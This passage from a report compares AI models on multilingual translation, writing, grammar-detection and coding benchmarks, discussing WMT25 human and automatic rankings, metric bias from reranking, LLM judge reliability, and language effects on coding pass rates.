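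In English–Chinese, Gemini came ninth among the 18 machine systems. The winner was Algharb, which is built on the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Shy, Claude and Wenyiil (built on the same Qwen 3 model) also have rank ranges entirely above Gemini's. The evidence is noisier here, since 39 annotators shared the work and their agreement was only 0.23. This makes the order of the top few systems uncertain, but it casts less doubt on the finding that Gemini was not among them.

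Elsewhere, specialised systems tied with Gemini for the top rank. Algharb and Wenyiil did so in Ukrainian and Japanese, and Shy did so in Korean, Italian and Czech–Ukrainian. Shy has only 7 billion parameters, but it scored 1.7 in Bhojpuri, so it isn't a general substitute for a frontier model.

Gemini's lead was therefore broad, but human judges confirmed two exceptions, a large one in Egyptian Arabic and a smaller one in Chinese. These results cover translation out of English, Czech and Japanese. Human judges did not assess translations into English, where GPT-5.4 had its biggest lead in the George Mason study.

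### The automatic ranking

The WMT25 organisers released an automatic ranking before the human results were ready. For most language pairs, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) puts five scores on a common scale and averages them with equal weights. Two scores come from LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A) and three from the trained metrics MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the reliability of these metrics is unknown, the ranking uses chrF++ alone.

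Shy had the best automatic score in every human-judged pair except Bhojpuri, but human annotators put it in the leading machine cluster in only three. Much of the disagreement about first place comes from Shy alone. Without it, Gemini would have had the best automatic score in eight of the 16 pairs.

The largest moves were in Egyptian Arabic. The table shows places among the 18 machine systems that people judged.

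| System | Automatic place | Human place |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 13 |
| Wenyiil | 2 | 17 |
| Algharb | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Command A | 15 | 2 |
| IRB-MT | 17 | 6 |

The five component scores disagreed about this pair, which the final average doesn't show. CometKiwi gave Shy 0.658 and GPT-4.1 0.534. The LLM judge based on GPT-4.1, whose prompt named the target language, gave Shy 75.0 and GPT-4.1 84.1. That judge may have favored its own model's translations, but it also rated Gemini, Claude and Command A well above Shy.

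Shy fell less in other languages than in Egyptian Arabic. It dropped to seventh among the machine systems in Japanese and fifth in Estonian, but still ranked second in Russian and English–Czech.

### Why reranking raises automatic scores

The preliminary ranking carries a warning that it may favour systems that rerank their outputs. Reranking has three steps:

1. The system generates many candidate translations of the same passage.
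2. An automatic metric scores them. In quality estimation, the metric compares each candidate with the source text. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, it compares each candidate with the others, as if they were reference translations, and averages the results.
3. The system submits the candidate with the highest score.

The metric's score for a candidate can be written as s = q + e, where q is real quality and e is the metric's error. Choosing the highest s favours both good candidates and those the metric overrates. If the organisers then use the same metric, the same errors raise the final score.

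If q and e are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σq and σe, the share of the expected gain that is real is

σq² / (σq² + σe²).

Suppose σq is 3 points and σe is 4, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 5. The best-scoring of 16 candidates will be about 8.8 points above average on the metric but only about 3.2 points above average in true quality. On a second metric with unrelated errors, its advantage would be about 3.2 points. If the two metrics have similar errors, the advantage on the second will be between 3.2 and 8.8 points. Trained metrics tend to have similar errors, so averaging several of them only partly corrects this overestimate.

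Training on a metric has much the same effect. Shy's developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, with scores from a larger version of XCOMET and an LLM judge. The automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains Shy's fall.

Laniqo, a small system that reranks its candidate translations, shows the pattern within a single language pair. In English–Czech, it had the second-best XCOMET score of all systems. Both LLM judges ranked it last among the 19 machine systems that went on to human grading, where it came 17th.

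Cohere entered a tuned version of Command A that also reranks its outputs. Human judges scored both it and the ordinary model in eight language pairs. The tuned version had the better automatic score in all eight and the better human score in six. In English–Czech, the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. In Egyptian Arabic, it fell from 74.0 to 34.6, even though the automatic score improved. The two versions also differ in training, so reranking alone may not explain either change.

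Reranking can improve translations, so a reranking system's high automatic score may reflect better work. Algharb also reranks, and it won the human evaluation in Chinese after coming fourth on the automatic scores. But automatic scores alone can't show how much of a system's lead comes from better translation.

### WMT26 and the newer models

The organisers designed WMT26 to rely less on automatic metrics. The task description (WMT, 2026) lists 23 language pairs, including English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. The organisers planned to have people grade every main entry except broken outliers, showing them several translations side by side, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. They also planned to include fewer proprietary models, so the new ranking may be less informative about GPT, Claude and Gemini than the old one. WMT scheduled the conference for 28 and 29 October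 2026 in Budapest, and the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* opens with the findings paper. The latest full human ranking found is from WMT25, so automatic scores are the main evidence on newer models.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent on its own translation models, gives such scores for 20 of the WMT26 pairs. It leaves out Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, where large differences between models would be most likely. All the models below ran in thinking mode.

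| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.57 | 83.46 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.34 | 83.51 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 89.49 | 81.73 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 89.46 | 83.04 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.19 | 81.27 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.10 | 79.19 |

TransRubric averages the scores of two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model. DeepSeek, which ranks first, is therefore grading itself, and Qwen, which ranks second, is related to the other judge. GEMBA uses an open OpenAI model as the judge, and there Qwen scores 0.05 points higher than DeepSeek. When *Hy-MT3* averages these results with those from three other sets of translation tests, DeepSeek is still first on TransRubric, but on GEMBA Claude is first and DeepSeek is fourth.

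Both judges rank Gemini below GPT and Claude on the WMT26 texts, the reverse of the order human raters gave in 2025. But on FLORES-200, an older test set, GEMBA scores Gemini above GPT for translation between English and 31 other languages, 92.33 to 91.80.

LLM judges do agree with people better than older metrics do. *Hy-MT3* cites results from eight WMT26 language pairs on how closely each metric reproduced the human ranking of systems, where 1 is perfect. A judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.924, chrF 0.890, COMET 0.862 and CometKiwi 0.724. Oddly, chrF beat the two trained metrics, COMET and CometKiwi, perhaps because many teams now optimise for trained metrics and few for chrF. TransRubric scored 0.920 in the same test, but with Gemini 3.6 Flash as its judge instead of the DeepSeek and Qwen models used for the table.

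LLM judges may lose some of this advantage as teams start using them to choose among candidate translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates a pool of candidates and has language models vote between two at a time until one wins.

Individual human judges also vary. Tencent had ten annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and their scores for a single translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. WMT compensates by collecting roughly 400 ratings per system in most language pairs. Tencent's automatic scores have no comparable human check for the models at the top, and they are too weak as evidence to show that Gemini has lost the lead it held with human judges in 2025.

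## Which models write well in other languages?

In 2025, human raters compared 16 models on open-ended writing in ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first with an average of 6.13 out of 7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 6.09. The top ten models were within 0.26 points of one another. The order also depended on what the raters were scoring. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked fourth for natural phrasing and tenth for following instructions.

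### Four ways to fail

Suppose a user asks, in German, for an email requesting that a neighbour water the plants for a week. A model can fail in at least four ways:

- **Language:** It writes the email in Dutch.
- **Grammar:** It writes "mit die Pflanzen" where German requires "mit den Pflanzen".
- **Naturalness:** It opens with "Ich hoffe, diese E-Mail findet Sie gut", a word-for-word copy of "I hope this email finds you well". The grammar is fine, but a German would hardly write it.
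- **Usefulness:** It writes perfect German and leaves out the dates.

Each of these emails could be faultless in the other three respects. Language retention detects only the first failure. A user vote on a site like Chatbot Arena covers the whole reply but doesn't record which quality decided it.

### The WMT25 instruction task

The 2025 ratings come from the Multilingual Instruction Shared Task (MIST), which WMT ran alongside its translation competition. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes five sub-tasks. No team entered a valid system, so the organisers ran 20 popular models themselves.

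| Sub-task | What the models did | Languages | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Solved problems from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad | 15 | Answer key |
| Translation | Translated the WMT25 test set | 30 | Automatic metrics, with human grading for some pairs |
| Writing | Answered open-ended questions | 20 | Human ratings in 10 |
| Summaries | Summarised reviews written in several languages | 14 | Human ratings in 12 |
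| Judging | Graded translations, writing and summaries | 10 to 16 | Agreement with human ratings |

The next table shows how ten of the models ranked. The translation ranks are the automatic ones, and a dash means the model did not take part.

| Model | Puzzles | Translation | Writing | Summaries | Judging writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1= |
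| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1= |
| Mistral Medium | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | – |
| Command A | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | – |

These results come close to a single ranking. The same five models lead translation and writing, in the same order except that the top two swap places. Outside judging, the only model that beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on any task is GPT-4.1, which is ahead only in writing, by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale.

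The strongest evidence that rankings change between tasks comes from Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude scored 29.7 out of 100 on the puzzles and GPT-4.1 scored 23.4, but GPT-4.1 was ahead in translation, writing and summaries. Gemma 3 12B's rise to fifth place in summaries is much weaker evidence, because it, DeepSeek and the larger Gemma all averaged 5.72.

The translation column needs the most caution because human graders overturned parts of the automatic ranking. Besides the reversals in Egyptian Arabic, Kocmi and colleagues report that DeepSeek did much worse in Serbian than its automatic scores suggested.

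### Natural phrasing and useful content

The organisers prepared 100 writing questions in English, including a request for a news article about the opening of a shopping complex, then adapted them to each language and country. Native speakers edited these versions to make them sound less like translations. Human raters then scored the answers to 46 of the questions on three qualities, each from 1 to 7.

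| Model | Naturalness | Instruction following | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Claude 4 | 5.74 | 6.06 | 6.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.73 | 6.02 | 5.93 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.65 | 6.17 | 6.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.59 | 6.15 | 6.07 |

All 16 models scored lowest on naturalness, which was also where they differed most. GPT-4.1 leads overall only because of its naturalness score, as Gemini scores slightly higher on the other two measures. Llama sounds more natural than DeepSeek but follows instructions less well, so the better choice between them may depend on whether a user cares more about native-sounding prose or about having every point covered.

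The gaps are small, though. Each average covers about 460 answers. If scores for individual answers typically varied by one point, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.13 between two equally good models. Llama's lead over DeepSeek in naturalness is smaller than that, and DeepSeek's lead in instruction following is only slightly larger.

GPT-4.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Command A wrote the first drafts of the adapted questions, which may also have helped them. Three of the four took the top three places, but Command A came seventh, so any advantage was probably slight.

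### Summaries across languages

For the summaries, each model summarised a set of product or restaurant reviews in one target language. In 86.3% of cases, none of the reviews was in that language. Raters scored 18 summaries per model in each language for naturalness, coherence, faithfulness to the reviews and coverage of the main points. They knew the target language and English, and relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash's English translations for reviews in other languages. A mistake in those translations could have made a faithful summary look wrong.

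The leading model often changed from language to language. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average in five of the 12 languages and tied for the best in French. Claude led in Spanish, German and Japanese, GPT-4.1 in Russian, Gemma 3 12B in Italian, and Aya Expanse 32B, an open Cohere model, in Indonesian.

Most of this reordering could be due to chance. In Italian, the organisers found no statistically significant differences among the 17 models. In nine other languages, only Mistral 7B, the weakest, differed significantly from the rest.

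Egyptian Arabic was the main exception. Gemini scored 5.57, GPT-4.1 5.56 and Claude 5.31, and every other model scored below 5. TowerPlus 72B, a model specialised in translation, scored only 2.49, although it averaged 5.41 across all languages. Gemini was far behind GPT-4.1 at translating into Egyptian Arabic, but that weakness evidently didn't carry over to summaries, at least on this small sample.

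The organisers excluded Command R7B from the human rating because it wrote Polish when asked for Czech, and excluded two EuroLLM models because these often copied the reviews instead of summarising them. Other models left quotations untranslated or ignored the requested dialect, which lowered their naturalness scores.

### Linguistic puzzles

The Olympiad puzzles test reasoning more than writing. In one of them, the solver gets phrases in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, with their translations, and has to work out how to say "the male impalas' horns". The organisers presented the same 90 questions in 15 languages.

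Gemini averaged 36.3 points out of 100, while the winner of the human competition scored 79. People marked the human competition, but the models were scored automatically, which may have given them higher marks than people would have. Gemini probably had an advantage over some of its rivals if it ran in thinking mode, as it did for the translation competition.

The language of the questions hardly affected which models ranked highest. Gemini came first in all 15 languages and Claude came second in 14. Their scores varied more. Claude scored 35.5 in Portuguese but only 24.6 in English, its worst language. This is odd because models usually do better at mathematics in English, but Kocmi and colleagues warn that scores might vary just as much across repeated runs in one language.

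### The 2026 edition

The next edition of MIST does not test frontier models, because the organisers admitted only systems with fewer than 10 billion parameters. WMT's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) lists 24 test languages and three sub-tasks: answering questions about a passage, summarising, and answering open-ended questions.

A model's rank can depend heavily on the language. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes a version of the small model Qwen3-8B adapted to answer open-ended questions in ten languages. Among seven teams' systems, it came second in English, Portuguese and Spanish but sixth in Czech and Finnish. Its official score was 91.4 in English and 47.8 in Finnish. The score is based on how often a majority of three LLM judges decided that an answer satisfied the rules set for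 it, so it measures compliance more than style.

The training also lowered scores on one task. Sant and colleagues used another LLM judge to compare the adapted model with the original. Across the ten languages, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 3.60 to 3.88 out of 5, but the average for questions about a passage fell from 4.18 to 3.35. A developer's choice of training data can thus improve a model on one task and worsen it on another in the same languages.

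### What LLM judges miss

Fu and Liu tested whether judges are consistent across languages, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. The judging sub-task of WMT25 compared model judges with people. Kocmi and colleagues gave the judges the same instructions as the human raters. They then measured how often a judge placed a pair of models in the same order as people did, and how often it agreed with people about which of two outputs for the same prompt was better, or whether they were equally good.

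| Judge | Ranking models: writing | Ranking models: summaries | Same prompt: writing | Same prompt: summaries | Same prompt: translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | 0.95 | – | 0.56 | – | 0.36 |
| Command A | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
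| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The best judges ranked models well. The 16 models in the writing task form 120 pairs, so an accuracy of 0.95 means about six pairs were in the wrong order. However, many of the 120 pairs were easy to order, since people rated Mistral 7B almost two points below GPT-4.1. The mistakes were probably mostly among the leading models, which had similar scores and are the ones readers of a ranking usually want to compare.

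The judges were much weaker on individual answers. The best reached only 0.57 on the same-prompt measure, while Mistral 7B reached 0.45 even though it was barely better than chance at ranking models for their writing. An LLM judge can therefore produce a reasonable ranking from thousands of answers and still be poor at judging which of two Hindi letters is better.

In the writing task, all 13 LLM judges agreed with people less about naturalness than about any other quality, and naturalness was where the models differed most. A ranking by LLM judges may therefore miss some of the difference between text that a native speaker would write and text that only follows the instructions.

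Another problem was that GPT-4.1 gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries written by four to nine of the models. It still ranked models well, but Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' scores reflected superficial features of the text instead of the qualities being graded. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Spotting bad grammar

M-GATE, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether models can recognise grammatical errors in 30 languages. Its results are only indirect evidence of how well models write, because a model may make errors that it can recognise, or write correctly but miss errors in someone else's sentences.

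The benchmark comes from TrainAI, a division of the language and AI services company RWS, which has a commercial interest in the results. In *AI's language gap is closing* (2026), RWS concluded from an earlier study that companies need "continuous, expert-led evaluation", the kind of service it sells. The test sentences are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't check them.

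*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can recognise grammatical mistakes. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences to test points of grammar that English lacks. One Finnish example has "Thaimaaseen" for "to Thailand" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan". The final test has 50 faulty and 50 correct sentences in each language, and the model answers yes or no to whether each sentence contains a mistake.

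The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of faulty sentences the model flags, FN the number it misses, TN the number of correct sentences it accepts, and FP the number it wrongly flags. Perfect answers give an MCC of 1, and guessing gives about 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 53 models, flagged 78% of the faulty sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones. For one language, that is 39 of 50 faulty sentences and 29 of 50 correct ones, which gives an MCC of about 0.37. Its reported average was 0.36. Claude Fable 5 was the only other model above 0.3, and 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance.

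These scores are low because the team used only sentences that at least two models on a panel of five got wrong, and then kept the hardest of those. On a sample of ordinary errors chosen without this filter, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90. Most models can evidently recognise common mistakes, and the main test measures how they handle rare or deceptive ones.

The filter also affects the rankings. GPT-5.5 scored highest on M-GATE's other main test, translation, with 0.82 out of 1, but scored only 0.18 on grammar. Mistral's models were among the weakest translators but ranked in the upper half for grammar. Across all models, the correlation between the two tests was 0.56. On ordinary errors, however, GPT-5.5 is only slightly behind Gemini, so its weakness in grammar may matter to a professional proofreader but hardly at all to someone writing an email.

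Thinking mode changed the order too. It raised GPT-5.5's grammar score from −0.07 to 0.18 but lowered Mistral Small 4's by 0.28. Both models improved at translation.

RWS's publicity overstates the results. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?*, which carries the launch announcement, reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 "tops the entire field" of 70 models in Fijian grammar, while GPT-5.5 falls below chance. But Burkert and colleagues found that essentially all the models they tested scored at or below chance in Fijian. If 70 models guessed independently on 100 sentences, the luckiest would get about 62% right, so ranking first in Fijian is weak evidence of skill.

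In the same announcement, Meta's Muse Spark scores 23% in Fijian. That is too low to be bad luck, but the way the sentences were selected might explain it. The test uses sentences that a panel of models got wrong, and the panel included Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model. When Burkert and colleagues removed the sentences whose selection had depended on Maverick, the scores of Meta's models rose by 0.11 on average.

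*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) is an academic benchmark that avoids both the commercial interest and the selection against particular models. It contains more than 128,000 automatically built sentence pairs in 101 languages, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. It covers far more languages than M-GATE but tests only two types of agreement between subject and verb.

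M-GATE's translation test partly addresses the weakness of LLM judges. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three judges compare the two English versions, so they never have to read Khmer or Tigrinya. Their average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists, and agreement was just as good for low-resource languages as for the others. But because nobody checks the text in the other language, a stilted translation can score full marks if its meaning survives translation back into English.

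### Models that talk to themselves

MUG-Eval does without judges altogether. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *MUG-Eval*, had two copies of the same model solve a problem together in a given language. If the first copy writes unclearly, the second should fail. There are three tasks:

1. **Twenty questions:** One copy knows a secret word. The other has a list of 100 candidates and asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions in the target language.
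2. **Reading:** One copy has a passage. The other has a multiple-choice question about it and asks up to ten yes-or-no questions to find the answer.
3. **Code:** One copy describes a Python function in the target language. The other rebuilds it from the description, and unit tests check the result.

In the first two tasks, the replies are just "yes", "no" or "maybe" in English. GlotLID checks the language of the questions and descriptions, and the wrong language counts as a failure. The scores below are the percentages of tasks completed across 30 languages, for the six strongest of the eight models.

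| Model | Twenty questions | Reading | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 70.1 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9 | 66.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 62.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.2 | 61.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.0 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.8 | 61.2 | 58.0 |

Each task has a different leader, although Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the first by only 0.05 points. Neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks above the other, because GPT-4o is ahead by ten points on the twenty-questions task and Gemini 2.0 Flash is ahead by three on the code task. GPT-4o matches or beats the bottom three models in the table on every task. All eight models are now old, so the results are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a model.

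Song and colleagues report correlations above 0.75 between their tasks and established benchmarks. This supports the method as a rough measure of ability, but it doesn't show that the tasks would rank the best models correctly, because the comparison includes weak models and low-resource languages, which make a high correlation easier to get.

The method also doesn't measure how natural the writing sounds. Two copies of a model share the same habits, so if one uses an odd Swahili word for "comet", the other may well understand it even though a Swahili speaker would not. Some failures may also have little to do with language. In the code task, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 90.9% of the items in English and 84.4% in medium-resource languages, but only 74.6% in high-resource ones. Weak French or German is unlikely to explain the lower score, so the model may have broken one of the task's other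 rules, such as the ban on copying more than 20 consecutive characters of the code into the description.

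## Does the language of the request change who codes best?

The language of the request seems to matter little for the strongest general models. In a test that LILT announced in August 2026, three frontier models attempted the same long coding tasks with instructions in German, Hindi or Chinese and then in English. No pass rate changed by more than 7 percentage points. Language matters far more for models with narrower training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a specialised coding model, solved 90% of a set of short problems in English but under 2% in the least-resourced languages.

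### One problem in 204 languages

Most tests of this kind start from HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has an English description, a reference solution and a few unit tests. Researchers translate the description but keep the same tests, so a correct program has to do the same thing whatever language the description is in. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes all the tests.

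*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) covered 23 human languages, and *mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) extended the method to 204. The mHumanEval team used three translation systems to produce up to 13 versions of each description and kept the one with the best automatic quality score. Native speakers with a background in computing also translated all 164 descriptions by hand into 15 of the languages.

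One of the paper's examples shows why the tests have to run the code. The task was to detect prime numbers, but the Zulu version rendered "prime number" as "Inombolo Eyinhloko", which the paper translates into English as "primary numbers". GPT-4o took this to mean significant digits and wrote a function that keeps only the digits of a number, so that 123.456 becomes "123456". The function runs without an error, but a unit test for primes might call it with 7 and expect "True", and it would return "7". The mistake is at least partly due to the translation, because "primary numbers" could mislead a fluent reader too.

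Some models fail before their code can run. When asked in Rundi for a program to find the largest number in a list, Cohere's Aya replaced the Python keywords "for" and "return" with "kuri" and "subiza".

### Which models lose most outside English?

Averaging the mHumanEval scores by resource class gives these percentages:

| Model | English | Other class 5 languages | Class 2 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
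| Claude | 93.8 | 85.4 | 78.3 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 84.3 | 77.1 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 40.6 | 1.7 |
| WizardCoder | 80.0 | 64.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 73.0 | 40.0 | 17.7 |
| Aya | 65.0 | 60.1 | 47.6 | 38.2 |

Aya ranks last in English but third in classes 2 and 0, where it beats both specialised coding models. Claude and GPT-4o score close to each other throughout, averaging 73.9% and 73.8% across all 204 languages. English scores therefore indicate the order of the two strongest general models fairly well, but they are a poor guide to how the other models rank.

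The exact figures are doubtful, however. DeepSeek-Coder scores 93.3% in Simplified Chinese and 2.3% in Traditional Chinese, although the two are largely the same written language in different characters. Claude does better in Tibetan (76.9%) than in Norwegian Bokmål (68.9%). Bad translations may be partly responsible, although machine translation normally handles Norwegian well. The results across programming languages are even stranger. All six models score between 8.6 and 9.3 points lower in Java or C++ than in Python, even though their Python averages range from 9.8% to 73.9%. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce such a uniform drop, and the paper doesn't explain it. The paper also gives conflicting names for the Claude model.

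Poor translation may account for much of the loss in small languages. Raihan and colleagues tested the 500 prompts with the lowest translation quality scores, all from classes 0 and 1. GPT-4o solved 48% of them and Claude 31%, while both average about 66% or more in those classes. Harder problems may also be harder to translate, so translation quality might not explain the whole difference.

Small samples also make these comparisons less reliable. On a reduced set with one problem per language, GPT-4o beat Claude by 72% to 61%, although they tie on the full set. The George Mason comparison, in which Claude led GPT-5.4 by almost ten points in code, also used about 200 items, so that lead is less certain than its size suggests.

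### BenchMAX

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark covering 17 languages, from English and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. Three native speakers corrected every machine translation in it. Its two code tasks are writing 164 short functions and solving 713 problems from programming competitions. The table shows averages over the 17 languages, alongside a word-overlap score for translation from English.

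| Model | Functions | Competition problems | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.2 | 60.4 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.6 | 45.5 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 29.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 24.7 | 16.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66.7 | 24.6 | 30.4 |

Huang and colleagues publish the code scores for individual languages only as charts. They summarise the drop from English as

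GAP = Σ max(s(English) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1),

where s(l) is the score in language l, n is the number of languages, and the sum runs over every language except English. A language in which the model beats its English score counts as zero, so random variation always looks like a gap. If a model were equally good everywhere but its scores varied around the English one with a standard deviation of 3 points, GAP would still come to about 1.2.

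The paper also checks whether a model solves the same problems in each language. It measures the overlap with an F1 score, which is twice the number of problems solved in both languages divided by the sum of the numbers solved in each. For DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, the average was above 0.9 on most of the six tasks checked, not all of which were coding tasks. If a model solved 60% of the problems in each language and the two sets were unrelated, F1 would be only 0.6. So for these models, a problem's difficulty seems to determine most results. The overlap was lower in low-resource languages.

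Another experiment gives a rough estimate of how much bad translation lowers scores. Three models translated the competition problems themselves and then solved their own versions. In Chinese and German, they scored 96% to 104% as high as they did with the corrected translations, but in Swahili and Telugu only 86% to 95% as high.

### Long tasks

Developers increasingly use models as agents, which run commands, read the results and revise their work over many steps. *MAPS* (2025) translated several agent benchmarks into ten languages, including SWE-bench, a set of real open-source software problems. Kim, Uhlig and colleagues report in *Terminal-Bench-LILT* that the average SWE-bench score outside English was only 1.3% lower in relative terms. They contrast this with an earlier study in which translating a different set of problems into Chinese cut pass rates by at least 13%.

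Translated agent tasks can be faulty. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) warn in *GAIA-v2-LILT* that a question may no longer match its expected answer after machine translation. GAIA is a benchmark of general agent tasks, and LILT reports that models scored an average of 20.7 points higher on its corrected and culturally adapted version than on the machine-translated one.

Terminal-Bench-LILT, which LILT also calls Multilingual Terminal-Bench, avoids translation by having native-speaking programmers write most of the tasks. One task asks for the frequency of each letter of the Czech alphabet in a text. The instruction doesn't mention that Czech treats "ch" as a single letter, so a program that counts "c" and "h" separately fails. The version in the paper has 30 tasks in each of ten languages, and each model attempts every task five times. These are the pass rates of the three best models:

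| Language | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 69.3 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Czech | 60.7 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| German | 51.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| Spanish | 74.0 | 60.7 | 68.7 |
| Hindi | 51.3 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Japanese | 70.7 | 57.3 | 52.7 |
| Korean | 58.0 | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| Serbian | 72.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| Turkish | 69.3 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| Chinese | 53.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
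| All | 63.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

Each model has the highest score outright in at least two languages, but the samples are small. GPT-5.5's 13-point lead over Gemini in Japanese is a difference of 20 runs out of 150, a gap that four tasks could account for. The tasks also differ between languages, so a low score in German may only mean that the German tasks were harder.

To isolate the effect of the request's language, Kim and colleagues reran the German, Hindi and Chinese tasks with English instructions and the same files and tests. Across the nine combinations of model and language, the pass rate changed by 3.6 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. Chance could explain a change of that size, since two sets of 150 runs would typically differ by about 4.6 points if every run had a 55% chance of success. Repeated runs of one task tend to agree, so the true figure is probably somewhat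 lower than 4.6. Gemini and Claude swapped first place in both German and Hindi, but by margins too small to mean much. The difficulty evidently comes from the local knowledge the tasks require and the text the program has to process, since a model given English instructions still has to account for "ch".

### Does the English order hold?

The original *Terminal-Bench* has 89 tasks in English. Kim and colleagues conclude that the order of models on their benchmark doesn't follow general coding ability, but their direct comparison with the English tasks is small. With thinking mode on, the three models scored between 60.0% and 65.3% on 19 hard English tasks and between 10.5% and 35.8% on 19 hard tasks from the new benchmark. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the new tasks were labeled hard after six models, including these three, had mostly failed them, whereas the English tasks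 presumably got their label from older models. The results suggest that models with equal skill in English can differ on local tasks, but they don't show how the order would change.

On LILT's current leaderboard, which covers 324 tasks and 12 models, Claude Opus 5 leads with 73.7%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 64.5%. LILT shows the scores by language only in charts. GPT-5.4, the second-best coder in the George Mason study, comes last with 31.9%, half the score of GPT-5.5. LILT ran most of the models at their makers' default thinking levels, and a low default might partly explain GPT-5.4's score. Claude Opus 5 ran at a high setting, which may have helped it.

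LILT has a commercial interest in these results. Its *Benchmarks Blog* presents the benchmarks as the basis of its "multilingual AI data services", and a test that frontier models fail outside English helps sell those services. Prospective task authors also had to show they could write problems that challenge language models, so the low pass rates partly reflect how LILT chose its authors. LILT has released only sample tasks from this benchmark. A second LILT project, LILTBench, went further by inviting teams to write tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. Claude's lowest pass rate was 22%, in Chinese, but LILTBench has only 83 tasks across 31 languages, so that figure probably comes from very few tasks.

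### Is code easier because the model only has to read?

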